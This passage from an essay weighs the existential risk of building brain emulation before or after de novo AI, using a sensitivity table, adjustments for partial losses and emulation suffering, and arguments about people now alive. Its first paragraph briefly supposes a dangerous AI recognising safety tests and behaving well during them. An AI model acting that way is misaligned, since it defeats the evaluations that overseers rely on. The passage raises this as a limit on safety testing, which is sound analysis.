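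Even a crude test would help. In one of Bostrom's 2026 models, a system's probability of failing a safety test equals its true risk. Such tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible. If our forecaster ran one such test, a pass would lower her average q to 18% and a failure would raise it to 82%. Using the result to choose the order would reduce her average risk to 39.8%, giving her about half the benefit of perfect knowledge. Real tests would be less informative if a dangerous system could recognise them and behave well.

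The table shows which of the five inputs most often change the verdict. Each input has a low and a high value, which gives 32 combinations. We can change one input from low to high under 16 different settings of the other four, and the table counts how many of those 16 changes reverse the verdict. Because estimates of q vary so much, one column uses a wide range for q and another uses a narrow one.

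| Input and its two values | Reversals with q at 10% or 60% | Reversals with q at 20% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first risk (q) | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| First-step risk (p1), 5% or 20% | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Proportional reduction (r), 10% or 50% | 3 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Interval risk (h), 0% or 5% | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Chance that AI follows (s), 50% or 100% | 3 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The counts depend on the ranges, but q matters most when people disagree about it as much as they do now. Raising the upper value of r to 90% adds no reversals to the wide column. If evidence narrowed q to between 20% and 40%, the danger of emulation itself would matter as much as q, and nobody has published an estimate of that danger.

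### What a single probability leaves out

Under T, every future counts as either ruined or safe. Bostrom notes in *Existential Risks* (2002) that even a Nazi-style Reich would count as safe if it lasted only a decade, because humanity could eventually recover. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys other ways to draw the line and discusses whether to judge a loss before or after the event.

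A small permanent loss can matter as much as a small risk of extinction. In the close case, AI first carries a 30% risk and emulation first carries 28.9%. Suppose that competition among emulations also leaves every surviving future 5% worse than it would otherwise have been. That loss is too small to count as drastic, so T doesn't change. But it affects the 71% of worlds that survive, so it is as bad as adding 3.6 percentage points to the risk of total ruin, which makes emulation first the worse choice.

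Failures can also be partial, which could favour emulation. If futures ruined by altered emulations and other failures of the first transition kept 40% of their value on average, while those ruined by AI kept none, the 10% risk from emulation would count as 6%. The expected loss in the close case would fall from 28.9 to 24.9 points.

Suffering that ends before the future is settled doesn't count towards T. A million emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a billion subjective years in one calendar year. If they spent 1% of that time in misery, perhaps because programmers were testing alterations on them, that would be ten million years of misery. Someone could reasonably reject developing emulation first for this reason, even if it slightly lowered the existential risk. De novo AIs might suffer too, so the comparison depends on which machine minds are conscious and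 how people would treat them.

People alive today also have an interest in speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a world where 1% of people die each year and superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. For people living in that world, getting superintelligence a year sooner might be worth raising the risk to 21%. He also notes that, because most people are unlikely to die in any given year, each year's population might vote for one more year of delay, and superintelligence would never arrive even though everyone wanted it eventually.

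Figures from Bostrom's 2026 paper show how many expected years of life people now alive could lose in a long wait for emulation. If they have an average of 40 years left, modelled as a constant death rate, only about 47% of them would still be alive in thirty years. The following estimates assume that success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years, every catastrophe kills everyone, and AI follows emulation immediately. With q at 30%, building AI now gives a person an expected 980 years. Waiting thirty years for emulation, with p1 at 10% and r at 30%, gives about 490, or about 680 if the wait removed all the risk. On these assumptions, people now alive do better with emulation first only if q is above about 80%, compared with 27% when the aim is only to avoid existential catastrophe.

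That 80% depends on catastrophes killing everyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might let many people live, perhaps for a long time. A future without freedom could then seem acceptable if we counted only years of life. He tries to correct for such cases by weighting years for quality, but using T can still lead to the opposite judgment of a future from using life expectancy.

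Many readers disliked the conclusion the 2026 paper seemed to support. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning people his age have more to gain from speed than young people do, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Emulation could also make it much less urgent to build AI. Bostrom calculates that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, they could wait fifty years for safer AI with no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would involve now. *Superintelligence 27* observes that people who care only about those now alive should become much more cautious once they have a fair chance of very long lives. Uploading might give them that chance, provided it was widely available and they accepted that a copy of a person is the same person. They would then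 have good reason to want a long and careful interval before AI, although many of those alive today would have died before that interval began.
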